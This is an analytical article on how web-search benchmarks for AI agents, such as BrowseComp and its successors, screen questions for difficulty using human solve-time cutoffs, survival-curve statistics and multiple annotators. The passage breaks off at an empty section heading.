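# Using human solve times and independent annotators to keep search benchmark questions hard

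## What makes a question hard to answer by web search

A search benchmark is a set of questions that developers use to compare AI models on web research. Each question has a known answer that can be found on public web pages. Many benchmark builders test whether a draft question is hard by giving it to someone who did not write it. They time that person, who may use only web search, and drop the question if the person finds the answer too quickly. How much this test can establish depends on why the question is hard, and questions can be hard for several quite different reasons.

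Search benchmarks test search agents, which are AI models that issue web queries, open pages and answer questions from what they find. OpenAI and Google both sell one under the name Deep Research. In the typical set-up used by *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), the model can query a search engine for up to ten results at a time, fetch full pages and run Python code. It has up to 250 steps to reach an answer, and chooses each step based on the results so far. A grader, often another AI model, compares the agent's answer with the reference answer, and the agent's score is the share of questions on which the two match. Only the final answer counts, so an answer recalled from training gets the same credit as one found by searching.

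### Hard to find, easy to check

Automatic grading needs short, indisputable answers, such as a name, a date or a number. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, ran more than 20 systems on 289 Chinese questions, which produced over 5,700 answers. Long answers would take too much work to grade at that scale. The answers must also be hard to find, or every system gets full marks. This conflicts with another requirement, noted by Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, that the builder must be sure the answer is on the web at all.

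Writers meet these demands by working backwards from the answer, a method usually called inverted construction. Allabadi and colleagues describe how this was done for BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and which the later benchmarks here take as their model. The writer picks an object, such as a television series, and collects facts about it. The writer then chooses several facts that are each true of many things but together fit only this one, and asks for the thing that fits them all. One BrowseComp question asks for a short-lived 1990s series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father spent more than thirty years in law enforcement. Anyone who has the title can check it by looking up the cast, but someone without it has no good place to start, because many actors were born in Tennessee and the other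 clues are not much narrower.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 series aired in the 1990s and each of the three clues about actors fits one series in twenty. Any single clue leaves 250 candidates. If the clues are independent, all three together leave the intended series plus an average of about 0.6 others that fit by accident, since 5,000 × (1/20)³ ≈ 0.6. A fourth clue of the same strength reduces that average to about 0.03. Each added clue makes a second valid answer less likely, but the expected number never reaches zero, and a writer who started from one answer has no particular reason to come across the others. It is therefore easy to check whether a given answer fits the clues, but it can be very hard to check whether it is the only one that does.

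A clue that narrows the possible answers may also make a question easier by giving searchers something new to search for. In *HYPERBROWSECOMP*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using what they call fingerprints, which are clues that identify the intended answer but don't help as queries. Their example is a book that contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats. Searching for that detail won't find the book, but a reader who has the book can count the illustrations.

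### BrowseComp's scores and its successors

BrowseComp's 1,266 questions were very hard in the spring of 2025. Allabadi and colleagues report that most of the systems in the original tests got fewer than 10% right, and the best got about 50%. In their own trial on a sample of 60 questions, an open-source agent and two commercial ones, from Anthropic and Google, all scored zero.

BrowseComp did not stay hard for long. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 77.9% in December 2025. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, reports 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Using several agents together can raise scores further, and R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% alone and 93.3% in a multi-agent set-up. The benchmark now barely separates the leading models, since the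 1.1 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol amount to about 14 of its 1,266 questions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports that answers have leaked onto the public web.

Other builders have written new sets on the same pattern, some to cover other languages and some to be difficult for newer models. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions, written directly in Chinese because, Zhou and colleagues argue, translated questions often become simple keyword matches. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has 400 problems built around Korean sources and culture, 300 written by people and 100 by an AI agent. HyperBrowseComp has 423 questions in 13 languages, and about 64% of them need evidence from something other than text, such as a video or a scanned book. *LiveBrowseComp*, from May 2026, has 335 questions, each depending on a fact that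 became public in the 90 days before the set was assembled. Its builders drew these facts from continually updated feeds of news, films, video games, sports matches, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and left out anything famous.

Scores on the newer sets are much lower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gets 84.4% on BrowseComp and 45.67% on the human-written part of K-BrowseComp. On HyperBrowseComp, the best result Aji and colleagues report is 31.68%, from Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of this gap probably comes from the test rules rather than the questions, since a model may fail a question with ten searches that it could easily answer with two hundred. Lee and colleagues allowed ten search calls per question, and Aji and colleagues allowed 25 research steps in two of their three set-ups. According to Steel.dev, Claude Opus 5 had a budget of ten million tokens (the word fragments that a model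 reads and writes) for its BrowseComp score.

### Four kinds of difficulty

A question can be hard to answer by web search because the knowledge is obscure, the reasoning is difficult, the search is long, or the wording is bad. Most real questions involve more than one of these causes, but it helps to look at cases where one dominates.

Obscure knowledge appears on very few pages, or deep inside one. A German question in HyperBrowseComp starts from a video in which a YouTuber tries out an update to a driving game and remarks that the designers got the paving of one sidewalk wrong. The solver has to find that remark, locate the real street, notice the bank a few meters back, and check the bank's pay report for 2010 to see which division had the second-highest operating profit. Much of the difficulty is in finding the remark, because a text query is unlikely to reach something said in a single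 video. A regular viewer of the channel might identify the street within a minute, so obscurity depends a good deal on who is searching.

A question can still require hard reasoning after the searcher has found the right pages. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions over a collection of about 40 million files from Wikipedia and US government data. To answer one of them, a searcher must identify the neighborhoods that border Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, list their elementary schools, keep those with an average class size of at most ten between 2008 and 2011, and find which of these had the fewest violent incidents. This takes eight steps in all, and most depend on the result of an earlier one, so an early mistake can make later results wrong too.

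A long search consists of many easy steps. One K-BrowseComp question asks for a song that is the fourth track on an album from 2025, has a title of five characters without spaces, and contains the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times in its lyrics. (The answer is "Convenience Store Girl".) Anyone who reads Korean can check one song against those clues, but the search is hard because there are so many albums.

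Wang and colleagues measure reasoning intensity by the number of documents a task needs, and search intensity by the number of documents in the collection. Both measures are rough. A well-indexed collection of millions may take only one query to search, and a task that needs eight documents may take eight lookups with little thought between them. Their results also suggest that the two kinds of difficulty are hard to separate in practice. Accuracy fell sharply as reasoning intensity rose, but most of the failures happened because the models never found or never opened necessary documents.

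Bad wording is an unwanted source of difficulty. A published BrowseComp-ZH question describes a well-known television drama through its cast: the second female lead entered the business in 1993, the female lead's husband comes from the city of Huzhou, and the male lead appeared on China's Spring Festival Gala "six years later". The six years could run from 1993 or from the drama itself, and a searcher who picks the wrong reading may find the right drama and reject it. One of the two sample questions in *LiveBrowseComp* refers to "that precise metric" before mentioning any metric. It also describes the World Health Organization as an agency whose acronym doubles as an interrogative pronoun, a crossword-style clue that takes time to solve but doesn't involve any search.

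It is not always easy to tell a veiled clue from an unclear one. Aji and colleagues want the difficulty to come from finding the answer, not from interpreting it, but they also describe clue chains full of "ambiguous overlapping information" as a way to make questions harder. A writer who has to disguise every name will write some sentences that are merely confusing.

### Three filters

Question writers are poor judges of how hard their own questions are because they already know the answers. Benchmark builders therefore check drafts against some combination of three criteria: the answer does not appear in the first search results, current models fail to answer the question, and people cannot answer it within a time limit.

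Checking the first page of search results takes the least effort. Zhou and colleagues had their writers try three combinations of keywords on each of three search engines (Baidu, Bing and Google), and a question went back for revision if the answer appeared on the first page of results from any of them. The rule in *LiveBrowseComp* covers the first three pages of results for the question's text and for trivial rewordings of it. Such checks catch many questions. When Lee and colleagues told an AI agent to write Korean questions that hid the answer, 168 of its 268 drafts failed at least one filter, mostly because the answer came up in a search.

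If a question passes the first-page check, no single obvious query returns the answer, but a second query built on the results of the first still may. The outcome of the check can also change over time. Allabadi and colleagues noticed that the same query returned a different ranking of pages each time they sent it, so an answer missing from the first page today may be there tomorrow. All 480 draft questions for BrowseComp-ZH had passed the first-page check and a check against two AI models with web access, yet people with a search engine solved 76 of them, about one in six, within ten minutes.

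From the start, BrowseComp's question writers checked that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research could not solve their questions. Later scores above 90% show how quickly this check stopped being informative. It also biases the benchmark against the models used for filtering. Lee and colleagues kept a machine-written question only if GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both failed it, and they sensibly report those 100 questions separately from the human-written ones, as a stress test. Aji and colleagues instead used models to screen out questions that need no search. They ran seven models without internet access and removed the 77 of 500 questions that the models could answer from memory. This doesn't show how much searching the remaining questions need.

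Testing a question on people covers the whole search, not just the first query, and the result does not go out of date each time a company releases a model. BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH set the time limit at ten minutes, and *LiveBrowseComp* sets it at thirty. A failure shows that this person, with these tools, needed longer than the limit, but not which of the four difficulties was responsible. If one person still has a hundred albums to check when time runs out and another misreads "six years later", both questions are recorded as unsolved and stay in the benchmark.

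## What a solve-time cutoff measures

A ten-minute cutoff gives the same result for a searcher who would have found the answer in the eleventh minute and one who would never have found it. How informative that result is depends on how widely solve times vary and on exactly what the benchmark's builder told people to do when they got stuck.

### Solve times vary by person and by question

Solve time is the time one person needs to find the correct answer to one question. It varies between people because they differ in what they already know. The same person would also be faster or slower on another day, depending on which query they thought of first and how the search engine ranked the pages. So each question has a distribution of solve times, and a single attempt is one draw from it.

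S(t) is the probability that a randomly chosen person's solve time, T, is longer than t, meaning the person still has no answer after t minutes. A plot of S(t) against t is a survival curve. It starts at 1 and never rises. If some people would never solve the question, it levels off above zero.

A solve-time cutoff removes a question if an annotator solves it within a set time, c. If one annotator tries the question, it survives with probability S(c), the share of people who would not have solved it by time c. Solve times affect this probability only through whether they fall before or after the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is ten minutes. Everyone solves question A between the 11th and the 15th minute, and nobody solves question B in a whole day, so both always survive. Half of all people solve question C within five minutes because they know the subject, and the other half never solve it,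 so C survives half the time. Trying each question on several people, as *LiveBrowseComp* does with three, helps reveal that some people can solve C quickly, but only a longer attempt can show that B is harder than A.

BrowseComp-ZH gives one real point on such a curve. Its annotators solved 76 of 480 drafts within ten minutes, leaving 404, or 84%, unsolved. That figure is an average over drafts, and with one attempt per draft we can't tell how much the chance of being solved varied between them. If every draft had a 16% chance of being solved by whoever tried it, a second round with new people would remove about 64 of the remaining 404. If instead anyone could solve those 76 within ten minutes and no one could solve the rest in that time, a second round would remove none.

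### Three instructions about time

Papers often mention a figure such as "two hours" in passing. It may be a time limit or the minimum time a person had to spend before giving up, though readers tend to assume it is a limit. Some studies instead ask people to work as fast as they can, and these three instructions produce different data.

A strict limit stops everyone after the same amount of time. Zhou and colleagues gave each annotator ten minutes, after which an unsolved draft counted as highly difficult if its structure was logical and its answer verifiable. Lee and colleagues set a 30-minute limit when they tested people on 60 finished K-BrowseComp questions, but they used the results to compare human and model scores, not to screen questions. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a two-hour limit for the same purpose. AI agents compose its 800 English and Chinese questions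 from recent web pages. Six people tried 100 questions each, with a browser but no AI assistant, and solved 22% of them (24% in English and 20% in Chinese). With a strict limit, the builder knows for every search either how long the solve took or that it would have taken longer than the limit.

A minimum effort rule sets the earliest point at which a person may give up, but not when they have to stop. In the human study that accompanies *LiveBrowseComp*, people had to spend at least two hours on a question before abandoning it. The same rule applied when the benchmark's future question writers trained on ten BrowseComp questions. In EvoBrowseComp, by contrast, two hours is the maximum. A minimum prevents people from quitting after five minutes, but it makes the solve rate harder to interpret, since the rate is the share of questions people had solved by the time they chose to stop, which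 might be two hours for one person and four for another.

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures how long tasks take people in order to find the task length at which small AI models fall behind large ones. Its dataset, HST-Bench, has 753 search and coding tasks. The instructions for the search tasks tell annotators to "BE FAST" and explain that the aim is to measure a person's best time. Annotators set up the question and the search engine side by side, read the question slowly, and then started a stopwatch. They stopped it when they found the answer, before typing it. They could also answer from memory. In general, at least three people had to solve a task correctly, and the average of their times became the task's length.

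This works well for tasks that nearly everyone can do, and most of the search tasks in HST-Bench are quick, with only 32 of 354 taking longer than 12.5 minutes on average. It would work badly for BrowseComp-style questions because the average leaves out failed attempts. If three people in ten solve a question, the average describes only those three. Alazraki and colleagues report high agreement between annotators (0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), but the tasks range from a few seconds to an hour, so annotators can agree on which tasks take seconds and which take half an hour while still differing a good deal on each one. They also discarded times more than two standard deviations from a task's average, to remove interruptions. This filter does nothing with only three times per task, because no value can lie that far from the average unless there are at least six.

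| Benchmark | Purpose of the timing | Instruction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Screening drafts | Another person cannot answer within the limit | 10 minutes |
| BrowseComp | Human study of the benchmark | Time allowed per question | 2 hours |
| BrowseComp-ZH | Screening drafts | Strict limit | 10 minutes |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | Screening drafts | A solve within the limit removes the question | 30 minutes |
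| *LiveBrowseComp* | Training writers, and a human study | Minimum before giving up | 2 hours |
| K-BrowseComp | Human score on 60 finished questions | Strict limit | 30 minutes |
| HyperBrowseComp | Human score on 30 finished questions | Minimum before giving up | 1 hour |
| EvoBrowseComp | Human score on finished questions | Strict limit | 2 hours |
| HST-Bench | Measuring task length | As fast as possible | Averages from seconds to an hour |

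Only three of these rows describe a difficulty screen. In the others, a quick solve has no effect on which questions the benchmark contains.

### BrowseComp's two-hour study

BrowseComp's builders used a ten-minute limit to choose questions and a two-hour limit to measure how hard the chosen questions were. According to Allabadi and colleagues, each question had to be one that another person could not answer correctly within ten minutes. *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, a summary by the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, gives the results of the two-hour study. Experienced question writers attempted 1,255 of the 1,266 questions, working only on ones that other people had written, and solved 29.2% of those they attempted, or roughly 366, within two hours.

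A later experiment supports this figure. *LiveBrowseComp* gave BrowseComp questions to a new group of annotators, who solved 30%. The two results are close, though the new group worked under a two-hour minimum and some may have worked longer. Both results conflict with Lee and colleagues' description of BrowseComp as questions that people with a browser can't solve within two hours, because that was true of only about seven attempts in ten.

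Most of the questions were still unsolved after two hours, twelve times the ten-minute cutoff. The cutoff removes the easiest questions, but it can't explain much of this difficulty, since it only required that another person fail for ten minutes. In BrowseComp-ZH, 84% of drafts passed the same kind of test. Most of the difficulty seems to come from the way people write these questions, starting with the answer and hiding it behind clues.

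### Attempts that end without a solve

When a person runs out of time or gives up, the solve time is unknown, but it must be longer than the time already spent. Statisticians call such an attempt censored. This is normal for hard search questions. In K-BrowseComp's human test, 44 of 60 attempts ran to the full 30 minutes without an answer.

In an invented example of how censoring affects the usual averages, ten people try the same question. Four solve it, after 12, 25, 40 and 70 minutes, and the other six give up at 120 minutes.

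| Minutes | Event | Share still without the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All ten start | 100% |
| 12 | First solve | 90% |
| 25 | Second solve | 80% |
| 40 | Third solve | 70% |
| 70 | Fourth solve | 60% |
| 120 | The other six give up | 60% |

The right-hand column traces the survival curve, which drops by a tenth at each solve and stays flat in between.

The four solvers took (12 + 25 + 40 + 70) / 4 = 36.75 minutes on average. On its own, this average makes the question look like it takes about half an hour, even though most people failed to solve it in two hours. A stricter time limit would also make the same question look easier. If the builder had stopped everyone at 30 minutes, only the solves at 12 and 25 minutes would have counted, and the average would have been 18.5 minutes.

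Another option is to count each failure as 120 minutes, which gives (147 + 6 × 120) / 10 = 86.7 minutes. This is the mean truncated at 120 minutes, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. It is a fair summary if the limit is reported with it. However, it is only a lower bound on the true average solve time, because the six who failed would have needed more than 120 minutes and might never have succeeded. If all six had searched for four hours and still failed, the same calculation would give 158.7 minutes.

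The median solve time is the time by which half the people have the answer. Here the curve never falls to 50%, so the median is somewhere beyond 120 minutes, and the data can't show where. Sorting the ten recorded times and taking the middle would give 120 minutes, which is just the time limit.

Extending a curve like this at a steady pace probably overstates how many questions people would solve with more time. The pace is likely to slow down because people solve the easy questions early, which leaves the harder ones, and because they run out of ideas. If every minute of search had the same chance of success, BrowseComp's 29.2% in two hours would imply that people solve half the questions in about four hours. (The unsolved share would be S(t) = e^(−ht), with h at about 0.0029 per minute, and it would reach 0.5 after 241 minutes.)

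In practice, people give up at different times, especially under a minimum-effort rule. Suppose one of the six had left after 30 minutes. The standard method, published by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier in 1958, counts people only while they are searching. At each solve, it multiplies the curve by the share of people still searching who did not just find the answer. The first two solves lower the curve to 80%, as before. Seven people are searching at minute 40, and one of them succeeds, so the curve falls to 80% × 6/7 = 68.6%. The next solve, at minute 70, lowers it to 68.6% × 5/6 = 57.1%.

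The result is slightly below the earlier 60% because the method assumes that the person who left would have done as well as those who stayed. People who give up have usually run out of leads, so this assumption tends to make questions look a little easier than they are. Requiring a minimum effort limits this bias, since nobody leaves in the first hour or two.

A solve-time cutoff also needs a rule for wrong answers. In K-BrowseComp's test, people could submit only one answer, so a wrong one ended the attempt. If people could keep trying until time ran out, the same person would have more chances to succeed.

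### HyperBrowseComp's timings

Aji and colleagues timed native speakers on 30 HyperBrowseComp questions, ten in each of three languages. Their times include every attempt, whatever its outcome.

| Language | Right | Wrong | Gave up | Mean (minutes) | Median (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 | 3 | 1 | 40.2 | 34.7 |
| Thai | 3 | 5 | 2 | 159.7 | 60.3 |
| Vietnamese | 6 | 3 | 1 | 68.6 | 57.9 |
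| All | 15 | 11 | 4 | 89.5 | 54.6 |

These times record when people stopped, and only half of them are solve times. The 11 wrong answers matter more than the four give-ups, because a person who is confidently wrong after 20 minutes lowers the average. The median of 54.6 minutes is therefore the time by which half of the attempts had ended, not the time by which half had succeeded. If the 15 failures count as unsolved, the share of attempts solved reaches 50% only at the last correct answer, so the median solve time is that of the slowest successful searcher.

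The Thai mean of 159.7 minutes is oddly high next to the median of 60.3. The ten attempts took 1,597 minutes in total, and given the median, the five shortest can account for at most about 302 of those. The five longest must then average at least 259 minutes, so at least one person spent more than four hours on a single question. Under the guidelines, people were to spend only an hour on each question and could then give up, but some evidently carried on. Thai alone accounts for 59% of all the time in the study, and without it the overall mean would be 54.4 minutes. This isn't enough to conclude that Thai questions are harder to search for, because each language had only ten questions and different people answered them.

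### Clock time and active time

It is also unclear whether anyone actually spent four hours searching. Aji and colleagues used a platform that recorded elapsed time for each question, which can include breaks such as lunch. Active time excludes breaks, but someone has to decide what counts as one. In HST-Bench, annotators ran their own stopwatches, so the recorded times depend on whether they remembered to pause. Software that tracks mouse and keyboard activity would miss time spent thinking without using either.

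Interruptions during a screen can only make a question look harder than it is. If an annotator takes a six-minute phone call during a ten-minute attempt, only four minutes are left for searching, and the question is more likely to be kept. Longer limits help somewhat, because the same call takes up 60% of ten minutes but only 5% of two hours.

Whether the clock includes reading time matters less for these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, who compared question lengths for EvoBrowseComp, report that the average BrowseComp question is 129 tokens, or about a hundred words, which takes perhaps half a minute to read. That is 5% of a ten-minute limit. The easiest tasks in HST-Bench take people six seconds or less, so half a minute of reading would be at least five times the solve time. Alazraki and colleagues therefore have good reason to start the stopwatch after the reading.

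### Choosing a cutoff

A longer cutoff removes more questions, but each removal takes more annotator time. The average time per attempt is the area under the survival curve up to the cutoff, so the invented example can give rough estimates of that time.

| Cutoff (minutes) | Solves among ten attempts | Total searching time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 | 2 | 277 |
| 60 | 3 | 497 |
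| 120 | 4 | 867 |

Raising the cutoff from one hour to two adds one solve and takes another 370 minutes of work. The extra time adds up across a whole benchmark. In BrowseComp-ZH's screen, the 404 drafts that nobody solved took about 67 hours at ten minutes each. In EvoBrowseComp's human test, the 78% of attempts that failed took 936 hours, if the test consisted of 600 separate attempts.

Where the curve is steep, small differences between annotators decide which questions are kept. Suppose the same ten people worked 25% slower, so that the solves came after 15, 31, 50 and 88 minutes. A 30-minute cutoff would count one solve instead of two, while a 100-minute cutoff would still count all four. A builder could find the flat stretches by testing a few dozen draft questions with a generous time limit before setting the cutoff for the rest.

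Part of any solve time is routine work. Around 39% of HyperBrowseComp's questions draw on video, and watching the right video may take 20 minutes. Such a question would pass a ten-minute screen even if the video were the first search result. The K-BrowseComp question about song lyrics would pass for the same reason, since a searcher who needs two minutes per song can check only five in ten minutes. A cutoff tests whether an answer is hard to find only if the cutoff is well above the time needed by someone who already knows the route. Builders could measure that time with little extra work. In *LiveBrowseComp*, verifiers already walk through the evidence chain (the pages and steps that link a question to its reference answer), so they would only need to be timed.

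A very long cutoff discards the questions with the best evidence that a searcher can get from the question to the answer. With a two-hour cutoff, BrowseComp would have thrown out the 29% of questions that someone solved and kept only the 71% that no one who tried them could solve. Ten or thirty minutes is a reasonable compromise for a screen, with a longer study afterwards to find out how hard the remaining questions are.

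### Missing time limits

The search benchmarks in this section all report some figure for time, which is better than usual elsewhere. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks for AI models that answer questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human score. Of the 49 that reported one, only one mentioned a time limit for participants, and 28 did not give the number of participants. Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation, since the studies themselves may have been well run.

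They also measured how much the missing details can matter. Across 960 questions about images, people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question answered 66.9% correctly. People who read the question first and could look for as long as they liked answered 81.0% correctly. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first group and six beat the second. Glancing at a picture is very different from searching the web for two hours, so the size of the effect won't carry over. But the results show that whether a model does better than people can depend on how long the people had.

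The most useful thing a search benchmark can publish is a list of attempts with the time and outcome of each, along with the instruction people received and what the clock counted. Readers can then draw the survival curve and apply any shorter cutoff, but not a longer one. For example, they can use data from two-hour attempts to count how many questions people solved in the first thirty minutes.

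## How several annotators per question decide what is kept

If only one person tries each draft question, whether it is kept depends heavily on who that person is. The invented question C, for example, gets into the benchmark half the time, although it is far too easy for anyone who knows the subject. Asking more people reduces the effect of luck, by an amount that depends on how many annotators there are, how alike they are, and what rule turns their results into a decision.

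### A screen with three annotators

*LiveBrowseComp* has one of the stricter rules, keeping a draft question only if three annotators all fail to solve it within 30 minutes. The annotators work separately, without knowing who the other two are, and may use only web search. None of them wrote the question or checked its answer, since people in either role would already know the answer. Each annotator records the pages visited, the route to the answer and the total time spent, then marks the question as solved or not solved within the time limit.

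A fourth person then cross-checks the three completed sheets. The builders use the same arrangement for their other two checks, which cover whether the answer is correct and whether the question depends on recent facts. A draft that goes through all three checks therefore produces nine sheets and three cross-checks.

The fourth person's task includes "resolving any disagreements", which makes sense for the correctness check. In the example that *LiveBrowseComp* gives, two people confirm the evidence and the third reports a dead link, so the fourth revisits the page and decides. The instruction is odd for the difficulty screen. One solve and two failures don't contradict each other, since all three results can be accurate, and the question is already dropped under the existing rule.

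A fourth person still has useful work to do. The example sheet for the difficulty screen gives annotators the question without the reference answer, so someone else has to judge their answers. A reviewer could also confirm that a solve took less than 30 minutes and that the recorded pages support it. For EvoBrowseComp's human test, Wang and colleagues had two data experts judge the answers, and a person who got the answer wrong kept working until the two hours were up. *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't specify whether a wrong answer ends the attempt. It can also be read as letting the fourth person dismiss a lone solve as a fluke, which would make the screen very different.

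### The chance that a question survives

Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator solves a given question before the cutoff. (In the earlier notation, p = 1 − S(c), so a longer cutoff means a higher p.) Each annotator fails with probability 1 − p. If the annotators' results are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all k annotators fail and the question survives is

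(1 − p)^k

| Chance p that one annotator solves it in time | Survives one annotator | Survives three | Survives five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |

Three annotators can only roughly separate hard questions from easy ones. They remove about a quarter of the questions that only one person in ten would solve, and they keep about a third of those that three people in ten would solve.

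By the same formula, three failures reveal little about any single question. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which three failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 0.63, so at 95% confidence three failures rule out only values above that. A question that half of all annotators would solve within the limit could easily have the same record.

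More annotators lower this ceiling slowly. One failure rules out solve rates above 95%, five rule out rates above 45%, and ten rule out rates above 26%. Getting the ceiling below 10% takes 29 failures in a row, which no builder will pay for on every question. *LiveBrowseComp* aims for questions that "ordinary users cannot solve within roughly 30 minutes". Requiring three failures can't establish that for a particular question, but it can make it true of most questions in the set.

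### Screening a mixed pool

The number of surviving questions that are hard also depends on which drafts the writers submit. Suppose they submit 200 drafts, half of them hard (p = 0.05) and half easy (p = 0.4).

| Annotators per draft | Hard drafts kept | Easy drafts kept | Hard share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 95 | 60 | 61% |
| 2 | 90 | 36 | 71% |
| 3 | 86 | 22 | 80% |
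| 4 | 81 | 13 | 86% |
| 5 | 77 | 8 | 91% |

With one annotator, 61% of the questions kept are hard, which isn't much better than the 50% in the original pool. Three annotators raise the share to 80%, and five raise it to 91%. Better drafts can help as much as extra annotators. If 80% of the drafts had been hard, a single annotator would have left a set that was 86% hard. This is a good reason to train writers, as *LiveBrowseComp* did, rather than rely on the screen alone.

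The screen's own results make the surviving questions look harder than they are. None of the survivors was solved by any of its three annotators, but some easy questions survived by luck. In this pool, a new annotator would solve about 12% of the survivors before the cutoff, compared with 22.5% of the original 200 drafts. The screen has helped, but measuring how hard the final set is requires attempts by new people. *LiveBrowseComp* used a separate group for its human study, made up of people who had not helped to write the questions. The share of questions that such a group solves in the first 30 minutes is a direct estimate of how many easy questions the screen missed.

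### If a reviewer can overrule a solve

The mixed pool also shows why the fourth person's powers matter. Suppose this person always dismisses a lone solve, so that removing a question takes at least two. A question then survives if nobody solves it or if exactly one person does:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

At p = 0.3 this comes to 78%, compared with 34% under the strict rule. In the mixed pool, 99 hard drafts and 65 easy ones would survive, making the set 60.5% hard. A single annotator does slightly better, at 61%, with a third of the work. The lenient rule's only advantage is that it loses one hard draft instead of five.

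The strict reading is probably right, since *LiveBrowseComp* clearly states that a solve by any annotator excludes the question. But builders who use a reviewer should list the grounds for disregarding a solve. A wrong answer, a late finish or help from an AI model would be reasonable grounds. The failure of the other two annotators would not be, because the others usually fail when one annotator solves a fairly hard question.

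### Other ways to combine the results

BrowseComp-ZH used one cross-checker per draft, which removed 76 of 480 drafts and left 404. If every draft had the same 16% chance of being solved, the formula gives a rough estimate of 286 surviving three annotators. The drafts surely varied in difficulty, so the expected number would be between 286 and 404.

Zhou and colleagues used a much more lenient rule for the same benchmark's earlier check with AI models. They sent a question back for revision if both GPT-4o and DeepSeek consistently found the answer with little effort. Requiring both models to succeed catches fewer questions than requiring only one. If each model had a 50% chance of finding the answer, independently of the other, both would find it 25% of the time and at least one would find it 75% of the time.

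Accounts of BrowseComp's rule differ. Wang and colleagues, who built LakeQA, report that a question had to be revised with additional criteria if another person could find the answer within ten minutes. Wells (2026), in *What Is BrowseComp?*, a blog post for the AI-monitoring company Galileo, reports that questions people solved more than 40% of the time were refined further. In both accounts, questions that were too easy were revised rather than removed from the benchmark.

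The 40% threshold is less clear, but it probably applied to a writer's whole batch, so that a writer had to make the questions harder if other people solved more than 40% of them. Applying it to a single question would require several attempts, because one attempt can only give a solve rate of 0% or 100%. A batch-level rule would be loose, because a batch of ten questions, each with a 30% chance of being solved, would have an 85% chance of passing. It could also leave questions in BrowseComp that a tester had solved within ten minutes, which the strict rule would have excluded.

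Revising a question preserves the work that went into the draft. However, the new version needs a new tester, since the old one may already know the answer. It may not be harder either, since an added clue can also help searchers.

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, also uses people who are expected to answer correctly. One of its makers wrote in a post on NYU's website that two experts in the relevant field and three skilled non-experts tried each question, and the writer could revise it once, after the first expert's attempt. The experts agreed with the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the expert's comments described a mistake they had made. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35).

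Most published GPQA scores use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) write in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* that a question qualifies for the subset if both experts answer it correctly and most non-experts answer it incorrectly. The expert requirement is slightly looser in the post by GPQA's maker, which also allows one of the two experts to be wrong if the error was a clear, demonstrable mistake.

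When the non-experts fail, the question is hard for outsiders, even with the web. When the experts succeed, that is good evidence that the question has a definite answer a qualified person can reach. *LiveBrowseComp* leaves that to its separate check of the evidence chain. Because Diamond requires two experts to succeed, it also tends to exclude questions that are hard for specialists. If each expert has a 90% chance of being right, both are right 81% of the time, but if each has a 50% chance, both are right only 25% of the time.

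GPQA could not have used the strict rule that one solve removes a question, because its questions have four options and people can guess. Across the full set, non-experts scored 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing, after spending over 30 minutes per question on average with web access, according to Zollicoffer and colleagues. If three people guess at random, at least one of them is right 58% of the time, so the strict rule would remove most of the questions that non-experts found impossible. Requiring only that most of them fail keeps 84% of such questions. A BrowseComp-style question asks for a name or a title and gives no options, so a lucky guess is much less likely and the strict rule can work.

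*VisBrowse-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of search questions that include images, has nearly the opposite rule. Two experts solve each question independently and document their reasoning, and the builders rebuild or drop the question if the experts can't reach consistent answers. The builders also require at least three steps and two pieces of visual evidence per question. These checks are good evidence that people can solve the questions, but they don't show that people find them hard.

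| Benchmark | Who tries each question | Result that keeps it unchanged | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveBrowseComp* | Three annotators, 30 minutes each | All three fail | Removed |
| BrowseComp-ZH | One other annotator, 10 minutes | The annotator fails | Removed |
| BrowseComp | Another person, 10 minutes | The person fails, or a solve rate of at most 40% | Revised |
| GPQA Diamond | Two experts and three skilled non-experts | Experts succeed, most non-experts fail | Left out of Diamond |
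| *VisBrowse-Bench* | Two experts | Both reach a consistent answer | Rebuilt or removed |

### Annotators who fail together

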